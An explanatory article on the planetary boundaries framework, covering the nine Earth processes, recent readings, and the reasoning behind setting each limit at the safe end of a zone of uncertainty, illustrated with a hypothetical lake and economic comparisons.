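# Planetary boundaries: setting limits at the safe end of a zone of uncertainty

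## What the planetary boundaries are

The planetary boundaries are proposed limits on how far people should disturb nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, among them the climate, the ozone layer and the cycling of nitrogen through soil and water. For each process, the framework sets a limit on something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Where scientists can give only a range for the point at which danger begins, the limit is set at the safe end of that range.

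Johan Rockström, founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, published the idea in 2009 with 28 co-authors, briefly in the journal *Nature* and at length in *Ecology and Society*. The co-authors included ecologists, an ecological economist, a historian of science, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who had popularised the word Anthropocene for an age in which human activity is the main force changing the planet. In the longer paper, *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) called their figures "rough, first estimates only". They set numerical boundaries for seven of the nine processes, but not for chemical pollution or airborne particles.

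Rockström and colleagues openly borrowed much of their approach. Economists had written about safe minimum standards in conservation since the 1950s, and *The Limits to Growth* had examined in 1972 how far the world economy could expand on a finite planet. The precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm, was already familiar in environmental policy. The group added a list of the processes that regulate the condition of the planet as a whole, with numbers for as many of them as it could.

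### The Holocene as the reference state

Limits on disturbance have to be measured from an undisturbed state. Rockström and colleagues chose the Holocene, the stable period of roughly the last 11,700 years (they rounded it to 10,000), more for its importance to people than for reasons to do with nature. Temperatures swung widely during the last ice age, but in the Holocene temperatures, rainfall patterns and the chemistry of air and sea settled into a narrow range. In those conditions people began to farm, and then to build cities. They put lasting work into particular pieces of land, which made sense only if conditions there stayed much the same. Rockström and colleagues argued that societies now depend so heavily on those investments that the range of conditions in the Holocene has to serve as the reference point for a desirable planet.

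Calling the Holocene "desirable" is a value judgement, and the authors did not hide this. Life went on when the Earth was much hotter and much colder, but they argued that the Holocene is the only state known to support societies like the present ones. It would be a poor standard if it were about to end naturally, but they cited modelling work suggesting that, without human pressure, it could last for thousands of years more.

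Choosing the Holocene as the reference does not by itself determine the limits, because each boundary allows some departure from Holocene conditions and the amount differs from process to process. The carbon dioxide boundary, for example, is 350 parts per million, compared with a concentration of about 280 before the industrial revolution.

### Control variables and the safe operating space

Katherine Richardson, an Earth system scientist at the University of Copenhagen and one of the 2009 authors, compares a boundary to a limit for blood pressure. A high reading is "not a guarantee that you're going to have a heart attack", she says in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026), but it raises the risk of one. In this comparison, blood pressure is the control variable, the measurable quantity on which a boundary is set. Doctors use it to track the state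 of the arteries, which they do not observe directly.

The safe operating space is the set of conditions on the undisturbed side of every boundary. In the medical comparison, it is the healthy range for everything the doctor checks, since a patient with normal blood pressure can still be ill from failing kidneys.

Rockström and colleagues wanted control variables that applied across a whole process, responded reliably when the process changed, and had trustworthy data. Few quantities meet all three conditions, so they chose pragmatically. For biodiversity they measured the final damage, using the extinction rate. For the ocean they used a chemical indicator, and for phosphorus they measured the human pressure itself, using the amount reaching the sea.

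### The nine processes and where they stand

Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany has published yearly readings in the Planetary Health Check. The latest edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, came out on 21 September 2026. In the table below, the boundaries, the high-risk lines and the 2025 readings come from the previous edition, *Planetary Health Check 2025* by Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025). The 2026 readings come from *A Living Planet* (2026) and *A Living Field Guide* (2026), online companions by Globaïa, the studio that draws the reports' figures. Both were online by July, two months before the report, so the final edition may differ in places.

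Several of the measures need explaining:

- **Radiative forcing** is the extra heat that human activity traps near the Earth's surface.
- **Biosphere integrity** means the health of the living world. One of its two variables is the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent.
- **Freshwater** has one variable for rivers and streams ("blue water") and one for the moisture in soil ("green water").
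- **Novel entities** are substances new to nature, such as synthetic chemicals and plastics.
- **Aragonite** is a mineral from which corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells. Its saturation state falls as seawater turns more acidic.
- **Aerosols** are airborne particles such as soot and dust. The variable is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because lopsided haze can shift where rain falls.
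- **Dobson units** measure the thickness of the ozone layer.

The zone of uncertainty, which recent reports call the zone of increasing risk, runs from the boundary to the high-risk line. Risk increases when forest cover, aragonite saturation or ozone levels fall below their boundaries, or when any of the other variables rise above theirs.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 | 2026 |
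|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 426 |
| | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
| | Plant growth taken by people (% of pre-industrial growth) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Land system change | Forest remaining (% of original cover) | 75 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
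| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed streamflow (%) | 12.9 | 50 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture (%) | 12.4 | 50 | 22 | 22 |
| Biogeochemical flows | Phosphorus applied to cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 165 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing (%) | 0 | none set | crossed | crossed |
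| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation state of surface seawater | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | 285.7 |

Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition places climate change, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and novel entities in the high-risk zone. Land, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk, and aerosols and ozone are still within their boundaries. Where a process has two control variables, the worse one seems to determine its status. Carbon dioxide alone would leave climate change below the high-risk threshold, but radiative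 forcing is at twice its high-risk value.

Seven boundaries have been crossed, by very different margins. Farmers and fertiliser makers fix more than two and a half times as much nitrogen as the boundary allows, while ocean acidification is past its boundary by one hundredth of a unit. A global average can also hide a regional problem. Aerosols are within the worldwide boundary, but Globaïa gives a reading of 0.32 over South Asia, above the proposed regional limit of 0.25, and the haze there is thick enough to weaken the monsoon.

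Year-on-year changes in the table call for some caution. Thompson reports that all seven breached boundaries are at their worst recorded values, but three of the 2026 readings look better than those of 2025: remaining forest rose from 59% to 64%, the share of plant growth taken by people fell from 30% to 21%, and the aragonite figure rose slightly. Forests do not regain five points of their original extent in a year, so revised data are the likelier explanation. According to the notes to Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), each edition applies its own definitions, so a reading can change when only the science has changed. The freshwater and fertiliser figures are identical in both years, probably because nobody had updated the underlying data.

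Rockström and colleagues placed each boundary on the assumption that humanity had crossed none of the others, because crossing one may shift the safe position of the rest. That assumption already failed in 2009, when they judged that three boundaries had been crossed, and it still fails now that seven have been.

### How the count went from three to seven

Those three were climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Will Steffen, Katherine Richardson and colleagues published a second version in *Science* in 2015 and found four boundaries crossed, adding land use. Richardson led the third version, published in *Science Advances* in 2023. It was the first to assess all nine processes, and it found six crossed, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*. PIK's first yearly Health Check, in 2024, also found six, according to Global Agriculture's *Planetary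 Health Check*. The 2025 edition added ocean acidification as the seventh, and the count stayed at seven in 2026.

Most of the boundaries added to the crossed list since 2009 were added when the way of measuring them changed. Some of the sequence does reflect deterioration, since carbon dioxide has risen every year since 2009. The freshwater boundary was originally 4,000 cubic kilometres of river and groundwater consumed per year, and humanity was under it. The 2023 version instead used the share of land where streamflow or soil moisture departs from pre-industrial patterns, and humanity was over it. Novel entities had no number in 2009, and once the boundary became zero untested chemicals, it was certain to count as crossed. The land boundary changed in 2015 from a cap on cropland, at 15% of ice-free land, to a minimum for remaining forest, and it first counted as crossed that year. Only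 ocean acidification was added on a control variable that dates from the original paper.

This does not mean the later counts are inflated. Richardson and colleagues dated the freshwater crossings to the early twentieth century, so on their account the 2009 measure had missed them. But it does mean the rise from three to seven cannot show how much worse things became in those years. The readings for individual boundaries are a better guide, as long as the definition has stayed the same.

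The cryosphere, the frozen parts of the planet, is a candidate for a tenth boundary and is not included in the count of seven. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed a safe operating space for it in *Science*, with separate variables for land ice, sea ice, snow cover and permafrost. They set each boundary at the edge of the range seen in the Holocene. Sea ice covered 16.5 million square kilometres in 2024, against a proposed minimum of 19.8 million. Land ice is still just above its minimum, but Globaïa notes that past warming has already locked in enough melting to take it below.

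### What the framework leaves open

The planetary boundaries are a scientific proposal that no government has signed, and crossing one breaks no law. They also don't prescribe a response to a crossing. Rockström and colleagues wrote that their approach "does not offer a roadmap for sustainable development"; it sets limits within which societies can choose among many paths. The paper proposes no taxes or bans, and it leaves to further work how societies came to approach the limits and how they might stay within them.

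Governments and companies have still adopted the framework. The Stockholm Resilience Centre lists EU action plans that draw on it, a 2020 report on New Zealand's position relative to the boundaries, and a long-term vision by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Each had to add something the framework lacks, whether legal force or a way to convert a global number into a national one.

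Ozone is the clearest case of the difference between a boundary and a policy. Under the Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, twenty-two years before the framework existed, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with a separate schedule for each group of chemicals. This stopped the thinning, and the layer has begun to recover slowly. The boundary of 277 Dobson units came later, as a way of judging the result.

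## Threshold, zone of uncertainty and boundary

A threshold is the point at which one of the Earth's systems changes abruptly in response to a small further push. The zone of uncertainty is the range in which scientists think the threshold lies. The planetary boundary is a limit that people decide to set at the safe end of that zone.

Suppose a lake turns from clear to murky when more than 52 tonnes of phosphorus a year wash into it from the surrounding fields. Nobody knows this figure, but ecologists conclude from studies of similar lakes that the change will come somewhere between 40 and 60 tonnes. The threshold is 52 tonnes, the zone of uncertainty runs from 40 to 60, and the framework's rule sets the boundary at 40, the safe end of the zone. Better studies could narrow the zone, and a town council less worried about murky water might prefer a boundary of 50, but neither would change the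 threshold.

### What a threshold is

Rockström and colleagues defined thresholds as "non-linear transitions in the functioning of coupled human–environmental systems". A non-linear change is out of proportion to its cause. Their example was Arctic sea ice. Ice reflects more sunlight than open water does, so when warming melts some of the ice, the exposed sea absorbs more heat and more ice melts. They described thresholds as intrinsic features of such systems, which exist regardless of people's preferences or political feasibility.

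A threshold can move when other conditions change. Rockström (2009) and the same co-authors noted in the supplement to the 2009 papers that a lake's depth may determine how its water responds to extra nutrients. The Antarctic ozone hole required very cold air and enough water vapour as well as man-made chemicals. The threshold of 52 tonnes therefore applies to the imaginary lake at its present depth and temperature.

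### Gradual, sharp and folded responses

The supplement uses three curves, taken from the ecologist Marten Scheffer's work, to show how an ecosystem can respond to rising pressure. Each curve plots the state the system settles into against the level of pressure.

In a gradual response, each extra unit of pressure makes things a little worse, and there is no threshold. In a sharp response, the system barely changes until the pressure reaches a critical level, and then it changes a great deal. It still has only one settled state for each level of pressure, so easing the pressure brings it back along the same path.

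In a folded response, the system has two stable states over a range of pressures, and its history determines which of them it is in. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. An equation for the imaginary lake shows how it works. Let x be the clarity of the water on an arbitrary scale and p the yearly load of phosphorus in tonnes, and let clarity change over time at the rate

dx/dt = 3x − x³ − (p − 39)/6.5

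Clarity stays constant where the right-hand side is zero. Below 26 tonnes this happens at only one value, where the water is clear, and above 52 tonnes at only one, where it is murky. Between 26 and 52 tonnes there are three such values: a stable clear state, a stable murky state, and an unstable point that divides them. A clear lake stays clear until the load reaches 52 tonnes, when the clear state disappears and the water turns murky. If the load is then cut to 40 tonnes, the water stays murky because the murky state is also stable at that load. The lake clears only when the load falls below 26 tonnes.

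The lake also becomes easier to tip well before it reaches the threshold. At 30 tonnes, a storm that stirs up mud would have to reduce clarity by 2.4 units to push the lake past the unstable point. At 40 tonnes, a drop of about 1.7 is enough, and at 50 tonnes, about 0.6. Ecologists call this capacity to absorb shocks resilience. A folded system can therefore tip through a slight rise in pressure at the threshold or through a modest shock before pressure reaches it.

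Rockström and his co-authors included Earth processes with all three kinds of response. They aimed to avoid abrupt changes, especially irreversible ones, so the sharp and folded curves mattered most to them. They kept the gradual processes because these often determine how resilient the others are. Clearing land, for example, may have no planetary tipping point of its own, but it reduces the carbon that forests store and so pushes the climate closer to its thresholds.

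### Global thresholds and dangerous levels

The framework therefore needs boundaries for two situations, which Rockström and colleagues drew side by side in their 2009 paper. In the first, a process has a continental or planetary threshold, and the boundary is set short of it. The melting of the great ice sheets is the standard example. A single control variable may have several thresholds, since warming threatens ice sheets, monsoons and forests at different temperatures. Rockström and colleagues chose to stay below all the known thresholds, so in practice the lowest one determines the boundary.

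Where no global threshold is known, the boundary is set short of a "dangerous level", the amount of disturbance at which damage adds up to a serious concern for the whole world. Damage can reach that level by pushing another process towards its own threshold, as land clearing does to the climate, or by tipping many lakes, forests and savannahs at around the same time.

A dangerous level depends more on human judgement than a threshold does. The imaginary lake would turn murky at 52 tonnes whether or not anyone minded, but someone has to judge how many murky lakes amount to a global problem.

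The two papers of 2009 describe this second case differently. The longer one places the boundary at a safe distance from the dangerous level. *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), the short version for *Nature*, places it "at dangerous levels". The freshwater boundary suggests that the difference is mostly in wording. The supplement describes consumption of 4,000 to 6,000 cubic kilometres a year as a danger zone, and the boundary is 4,000. That is "at" the dangerous level if "dangerous level" means the point where danger begins, but short of it if the term means the point where serious harm is likely.

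### What the zone of uncertainty contains

Rockström and colleagues named four reasons why they could give only a range for each threshold:

- Scientists know too little about the thresholds themselves.
- Complex systems are inherently hard to predict, so some uncertainty would remain even with much better data.
- Other processes, including feedbacks, interact with the control variable and can strengthen or weaken its effect.
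- Nobody knows how long a control variable can stay too high before the system crosses the threshold.

Whether a system crosses a threshold depends on how long the pressure lasts as well as on its level. Some systems respond quickly, and the authors thought that Arctic sea ice was already reacting after a couple of decades beyond the climate boundary. Ice sheets on land respond much more slowly, and the ocean responds to phosphorus more slowly still. In the authors' tentative modelling, a phosphorus flow ten times the natural rate, kept up for 1,000 years, raised the share of the ocean without oxygen from 14% to 22%, still far from a complete loss. In such a case, the threshold is best understood as the level that would tip the system if pressure stayed there, and briefly exceeding it may do no lasting harm. The authors set no time limit for exceeding the boundaries, writing only that societies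 must not overstep them "for too long".

The safe end of the zone is the edge nearest to undisturbed conditions, and the high-risk line is the far edge, beyond which serious harm is much more likely. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, renamed the range the zone of increasing risk, because they had based it on more than "what is usually referred to as scientific uncertainty". The new name better suits gradual processes, in which harm grows with pressure, because risk rises across the zone even when scientists understand the process well.

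They also warned that nobody can draw a sharp line between increasing and high risk, so they adopted the graded colours that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for its risk charts, which shade from yellow through red to purple. The high-risk lines in the framework's tables therefore mark points on a gradient. But the researchers have to choose a specific number at the safe end, because that is where they set the boundary.

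### The placing rule

The 2009 framework set the boundary at the assessed "lower end of the uncertainty zone", which the supplement described as a strongly precautionary approach. The 2015 version replaced the "lower" end with the "safe" end and explicitly derived the choice from the precautionary principle.

The newer wording is more exact than "lower end". The lower number is safer for carbon dioxide, but the higher number is safer for forest cover and for aragonite, a mineral that corals need. The 2009 zone for aragonite ran from 80% of the pre-industrial level down to 70%, and the boundary was set at 80%. In these two cases, "lower end" makes sense only if it means the end with less disturbance.

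The rule is easy to write in symbols if the control variable always measures pressure, so that a larger value is worse. For forests, that means counting the forest lost. Let T be the unknown threshold or dangerous level, and let the zone run from L, the safe end, to U, the high-risk line. The boundary B is then

B = L

and the risk that people accept when they go right up to the boundary is

P(T ≤ L)

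which is the probability that the threshold lies at or below the boundary. For the imaginary lake, B is 40 tonnes, and the accepted risk is the chance that the water turns murky at 40 tonnes or less.

The framework puts no figure on the probability of crossing a threshold. The 2015 version called it "very low" at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty and "much higher" beyond the far end. The zone is therefore not a confidence interval, which has a known error rate. The method that produces a 90% interval, for example, misses the true value one time in ten. A 1% risk at the safe end and 50% at the far end would fit the 2015 descriptions, and so would 5% and 95%. As a result, no one can tell whether the carbon dioxide and nitrogen boundaries are set at the same level of risk.

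Rockström and colleagues noted that health regulators have typically worked with risks as low as one in a million, and environmental regulators with risks such as one in 10,000 over a lifetime. They found no agreed probability at which precaution should begin. They also thought reliable probability distributions would be harder to construct for changes to the whole planet, so they chose a single cautious value.

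The distance between the boundary and the threshold, T − L, is often called a safety margin. *Sounding the Alarm*, a review of health in the Anthropocene, adds that the size of this margin is uncertain. This is because T is uncertain. If the lake's threshold is 52 tonnes, a boundary of 40 leaves a margin of 12 tonnes. If the threshold is 41, the margin is one tonne. If it is 38, there is no margin, and the lake can turn murky even when everyone respects the boundary.

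Crossing a boundary takes the system into the zone of uncertainty, but does not mean that it has crossed the threshold. The further the system moves into the zone, the more likely it is to have done so.

### Where human choice enters

Setting B = L requires someone to decide where L is. Scientists can estimate how the risk rises with pressure, but how small a risk counts as "very low" is a value judgement. Rockström and colleagues listed several other value judgements, including what kind of environmental change is unacceptable and how long societies are willing to stay beyond a limit. The position of a boundary also depends on how well the people affected can cope, for example whether coastal communities could adapt to rising seas.

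The framework also covers only dangers within an "ethical time horizon". This horizon has to be short enough for the dangers within it to influence decisions today, and long enough to protect many generations to come. A threshold that no decision taken within that period could affect would not get a boundary.

The formula does not include the cost of meeting the boundary, so the lake's boundary would be 40 tonnes whether doing so cost the farmers nothing or put them out of business.

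The boundary for novel entities, the synthetic substances new to nature, is an exception. The framework has no zone of uncertainty for them and sets the boundary at zero. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, a critique that proposes a fresh start for this boundary, describes zero as consistent with a strict idea of precaution but inconsistent with the other boundaries, which allow some disturbance up to the point where risk begins to rise.

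### How new evidence moves a boundary

The boundary depends only on the safe end of the zone, so evidence about the far end does not move it. Suppose a new study shows that the lake cannot stay clear above 50 tonnes. The zone shrinks from 40–60 to 40–50 tonnes, and the boundary stays at 40. Similarly, the 2015 revision lowered the far end of the carbon dioxide zone from 550 to 450 parts per million and kept the boundary at 350. The boundary also stays at the safe end when the zone is very wide. The same revision proposed a boundary of 90% for an index of how intact plant and animal populations are, with a zone extending down to 30%.

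The risk can change even when the boundary stays fixed. Suppose the ecologists had estimated a 2% chance that the lake's threshold was at or below 40 tonnes and a 50% chance that it was at or below 50. Once the new study has ruled out everything above 50, the probabilities of the remaining values must add up to 100%, so the chance that the threshold is at or below 40 rises to 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 4%. Keeping the boundary at 40 tonnes now means accepting twice the risk. Holding the risk at 2% would require a lower boundary, but under the framework's rule the ecologists would lower it only if they no longer considered 4% "very low".

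Evidence about the safe end can move the boundary in either direction. If a similar lake turned murky at 35 tonnes, the ecologists would have to lower their boundary. If they found good reason to think that no such lake turns murky below 45 tonnes, they could raise it. The nitrogen boundary rose in this way. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues set it at 35 million tonnes a year as a first guess. For the 2015 version, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues used newer estimates of how much nitrogen rivers and lakes can take. These gave a range of 62 to 82 million tonnes, and they set the boundary at 62.

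Greater uncertainty also moves the boundary if it widens the zone at the safe end. If the ecologists had studied fewer lakes, they might have known only that the threshold lay between 20 and 80 tonnes. The middle of the range would still be 50, but the boundary would fall from 40 to 20.

### The assumption about the other boundaries

In the manuscript of the 2009 paper, Rockström and colleagues called their assumption that people had crossed no other boundary a "(strong)" one. It makes the accepted risk a conditional probability:

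P(T ≤ L, given that every other process is within its boundary)

The condition matters because thresholds move when other conditions change. In one of the authors' examples, a warming climate dries out farmland, leaving less good land and lowering the safe limit for converting land to crops. They had not analysed such interactions systematically, but their examples suggested that many would shrink the safe operating space. In the *Nature* paper they wrote that the climate boundary depends on staying within the limits for freshwater, land, aerosols, nitrogen and phosphorus, the ocean and the ozone layer.

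Richardson and colleagues found growing evidence that crossing either the climate or the biosphere boundary can make risk rise more steeply in the other. They called quantifying the interactions a major challenge and modelled one of them, the joint effect of forest loss and climate change on the carbon stored on land.

With seven boundaries crossed, the condition is not met even for aerosols and ozone, so the "very low" probability no longer strictly applies to any of the nine processes. In the imaginary lake, a run of hot summers could similarly lower the threshold from 52 tonnes to 38. The water would then turn murky even if farmers kept the load at 39, within the boundary of 40.

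## Reasons for choosing the safe end

The framework's authors could have set each boundary in the middle of the zone of uncertainty, or close to the high-risk line, and left people more room. They chose the safe end and cited the precautionary principle. The principle alone does not settle the matter. It holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off action, but a town that limits its lake to 50 tonnes of phosphorus a year has acted too. Getting from precaution to a limit of 40 takes a longer argument, with four premises:

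- Crossing the threshold would cause a catastrophe, or damage that nobody could undo.
- The threshold lies somewhere inside the zone.
- Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for its position there.
- People can afford to stay below the zone.

Anyone who accepts all four has good reason to stop at the safe end, because doing so avoids the catastrophe with a bearable sacrifice, while the case for a higher limit would depend on unknown probabilities. Rockström and colleagues never presented the argument in this form. They discussed harm, location and probability at length, but hardly discussed whether the sacrifice would be bearable.

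### Testing the premises

Rockström and colleagues wrote only that crossing a boundary "may be deleterious or even catastrophic". Where the damage is modest or easy to reverse, people could try a higher limit, watch what happens and return to the lower one if necessary. That would work for a lake with a sharp response, but a lake with a folded response would stay murky after people returned to the lower limit.

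People often do not know which kind of system they are dealing with. Even for the polar ice sheets, Rockström and his co-authors reported in the 2009 supplement that there was no consensus on whether large changes in ice cover show hysteresis. Testing this by experiment would require melting the ice. This argument is strong for ice sheets but weaker for the ozone layer, which has begun to recover.

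The threshold might also lie below the safe end, or not exist at all. The width of the zone is partly a choice. Green (2021) points out in *Ecological limits* that scientists' values influence how much evidence they demand before accepting a hypothesis about a threshold's location, and how they set the bounds of uncertainty. With the same data, a cautious ecologist might start the lake's zone at 35 tonnes and a bolder one at 45. Setting the limit at the safe end then adds caution to a range that may already be cautious. A defender of this rule could answer that a possible catastrophe justifies being cautious twice, but someone who sees only the final number cannot tell how much caution each step added.

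The claim that nobody has trustworthy probabilities is in some tension with the framework's description of the risk as "very low" at the safe end and "much higher" beyond the far end, since these are rough probabilities. If people knew nothing about the odds, they could not know that the safe end was safe. The best reply is that the rule needs much less knowledge than a full risk calculation. The ecologists have to find one load at which the risk is small, but they don't need to know how steeply it rises between there and 60 tonnes. The supplement cites a similar idea from Margolis and Naevdal, who proposed estimating bounds on the probability, including a level below which the risk of catastrophe is zero.

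The least secure premise is that people can afford to stay at the safe end. Rockström and colleagues described the boundaries as "non-negotiable" preconditions and did not estimate the cost of meeting them. If the town lives on what its fields produce, and cutting phosphorus to 40 tonnes would halve the harvest, both choices could end in disaster, and the fear of catastrophe would no longer favour the lower limit. The premise is also harder to defend now than before people crossed any boundaries, because they have crossed seven of the nine and the relevant cost for those is the cost of going back.

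### Older ways of setting a limit

The supplement compares the planetary boundaries with several earlier approaches, including the safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. The standard is the level below which people should not let a resource, such as the population of a species, fall. It is meant to minimise the largest loss society could suffer from an avoidable, irreversible change. Game theorists call this reasoning minimax.

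Suppose that meeting the lake's limit would cost farmers €3 million whatever happened, and that murky water would cost the town €20 million. The worst possible loss is €3 million with the limit and €20 million without it. Under minimax, the limit is the better choice, and nobody has to estimate how likely the lake is to turn murky.

Ignoring probability can also lead to absurd results. Under minimax, the farmers would spend €19 million to remove a one-in-a-million risk of losing €20 million. Richard Bishop showed in 1978 that the safe minimum standard is preferable to letting a species die out if a catastrophic, irreversible outcome is possible and the loss would exceed the net benefits of development. But the size of that loss may be unknown, and it may fall on later generations. As Rockström and his colleagues recount, a modified principle therefore includes an exception, which requires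 someone to judge what costs are unacceptable: "adopt the safe minimum standard unless the social costs are unacceptably large".

European governments used critical loads to control cross-border air pollution. A critical load is an estimate of how much of a pollutant an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, according to present knowledge. Scientists first calculated critical loads for sulphur and nitrogen, and later for heavy metals. The definition leaves unclear whether the limit should fall before any detectable damage or at the point where damage becomes measurable. The planetary boundaries rule is clearer because it always places the limit at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty. Critical loads have the advantage of being specific to each type of ecosystem, whereas a planetary boundary is a single global number.

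The approach most similar to planetary boundaries came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), in its advice for the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, held in Berlin in 1995. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), the council began with the range of climates that people and nature could tolerate, which it called a window, and calculated which emissions would keep the world inside it.

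The council gave equal weight to two principles, preserving creation and avoiding unreasonable costs. To preserve creation, it took the range of global mean temperatures in the late Quaternary, from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it, and extended it by half a degree at each end. To avoid unreasonable costs, it set a limit of 5% of gross world product.

The 5% that the supplement calls a level of tolerable economic cost was WBGU's limit on the cost of climate damage and of adapting to it. The council judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade would bring that cost to 5%, so its economic limit restrained warming, as its ecological limit did. WBGU left out the cost of cutting emissions because the estimates were too uncertain. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, later illustrated the approach with a limit on that cost as well, assuming that cutting emissions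 by more than 4% a year would be too painful.

WBGU deliberately set generous limits, whereas the planetary boundaries rule requires cautious ones. WBGU's upper temperature limit was higher than any temperature in its reference period and allowed another 1.3°C of warming. The council wanted to avoid exaggerating the emissions cuts needed. Even with these limits, it found that the world would have to bring carbon dioxide emissions almost to zero over several centuries. A generous limit can support the argument that at least this much action is necessary, but it gives little assurance that conditions just inside it are safe.

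### What leaving out cost gains and loses

Rockström and his co-authors thought their approach differed fundamentally from WBGU's in how it treated economics. They held that social and economic development should happen within the boundaries, so they did not weigh the needs of development against the boundaries.

Because the boundary is set without considering cost, nobody can move it by producing a higher estimate of what it costs to stay within it. If cost were included, the townspeople could not tell whether a limit of 48 tonnes for the lake reflected the lake's robustness or the farmers' lobbying. When the limit is based only on the danger, a council that decides to exceed it has to do so openly.

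If planetary boundaries are non-negotiable, the framework gives governments no way to choose between two that conflict. In an example from the supplement, returning carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million would require growing more forest, which uses water. The supplement estimates that this would reduce river runoff by about 1,000 cubic kilometres a year by 2050. Together with rising demand from farms, industry and households, that would bring water consumption to between 4,000 and 4,400 cubic kilometres a year, at or above the freshwater boundary at the time of 4,000.

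Economists would also ask how much safety each step towards the safe end buys. Let X be the loss from crossing the threshold, and suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between L, the safe end, and U, the high-risk line. Each unit of pressure that people remove within the zone then lowers the chance of crossing by 1/(U − L). Going all the way to the safe end is worthwhile if the last unit costs no more than

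X ÷ (U − L)

Suppose murky water would cost the town €10 million and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 tonnes. Each tonne cut within that zone then avoids an expected loss of €500,000. If farmers can make the last cut for less than that per tonne, they should go down to 40. If it costs more, the town would do better to stop inside the zone and accept some risk.

If the zone widens to 20–80 tonnes, the price worth paying falls to about €167,000 per tonne, because each tonne cut removes a smaller share of the risk. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the framework's rule stricter but weakens the economic case for it.

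Defenders of the rule can argue that if the loss from crossing the threshold is large enough, the calculation supports the safe end even in a wide zone. If the loss is €100 million, a cut is worth making at up to €1.7 million per tonne. This argument depends heavily on the premise that crossing would be a catastrophe, so it is much stronger for ice sheets than for processes in which harm builds up gradually. Defenders can also object that the calculation assumes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, which nobody knows to be true.

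Another option is to track costs and damage on a single scale. McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, recommend that governments monitor inclusive wealth, which counts a country's natural and human capital as well as its buildings and machines. Between 1990 and 2014, income per person fell in 23 of 137 countries, but inclusive wealth per person fell in 51, so the index picks up damage that income figures miss. But the total can still rise after a lake is ruined if new factories make up for the loss. A separate boundary for the lake would still show the damage.

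### Time to react

According to the 2015 revision of the framework, the gap between the boundary and the threshold also gives people time to notice warning signs and respond.

As some systems approach a threshold, they may recover more slowly from small shocks, fluctuate more widely, or flicker between two states. In the equation for the imaginary lake, a small disturbance takes about 2.7 times as long to fade at 50 tonnes as at 40. Someone who measured how quickly the water cleared after each storm could tell that the lake was nearing its threshold while it still looked healthy.

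The need for time to react would justify a margin even if the ecologists knew that the threshold was exactly 52 tonnes. Farmers need time to change what they do, and phosphorus already in the soil keeps washing into the water after they have changed. But placing the boundary at the safe end of the zone does not take into account how much time people need. If research narrowed the zone to between 51 and 53 tonnes, the boundary would move to 51 and leave almost no time to react. A margin for reaction ought to depend on how fast the system and its managers can change, not on how precisely scientists know the threshold.

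Warning signals of an approaching threshold may also be absent, false or too late to leave many options (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*). The best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, so the clearest signals are likely to come after people have crossed the boundary and used up part of the buffer.

### The threshold games

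A limit can be best for the group and still fail, because each participant gains by leaving the effort to the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects this problem by having 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in pollution. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not mention the climate.

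When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when the threshold was known but the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. When players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, groups bought 77 on average. One of the ten groups bought more than 100, and it still faced a 93% chance of catastrophe. Players in these groups had pledged about 16 chips each, twice what they bought.

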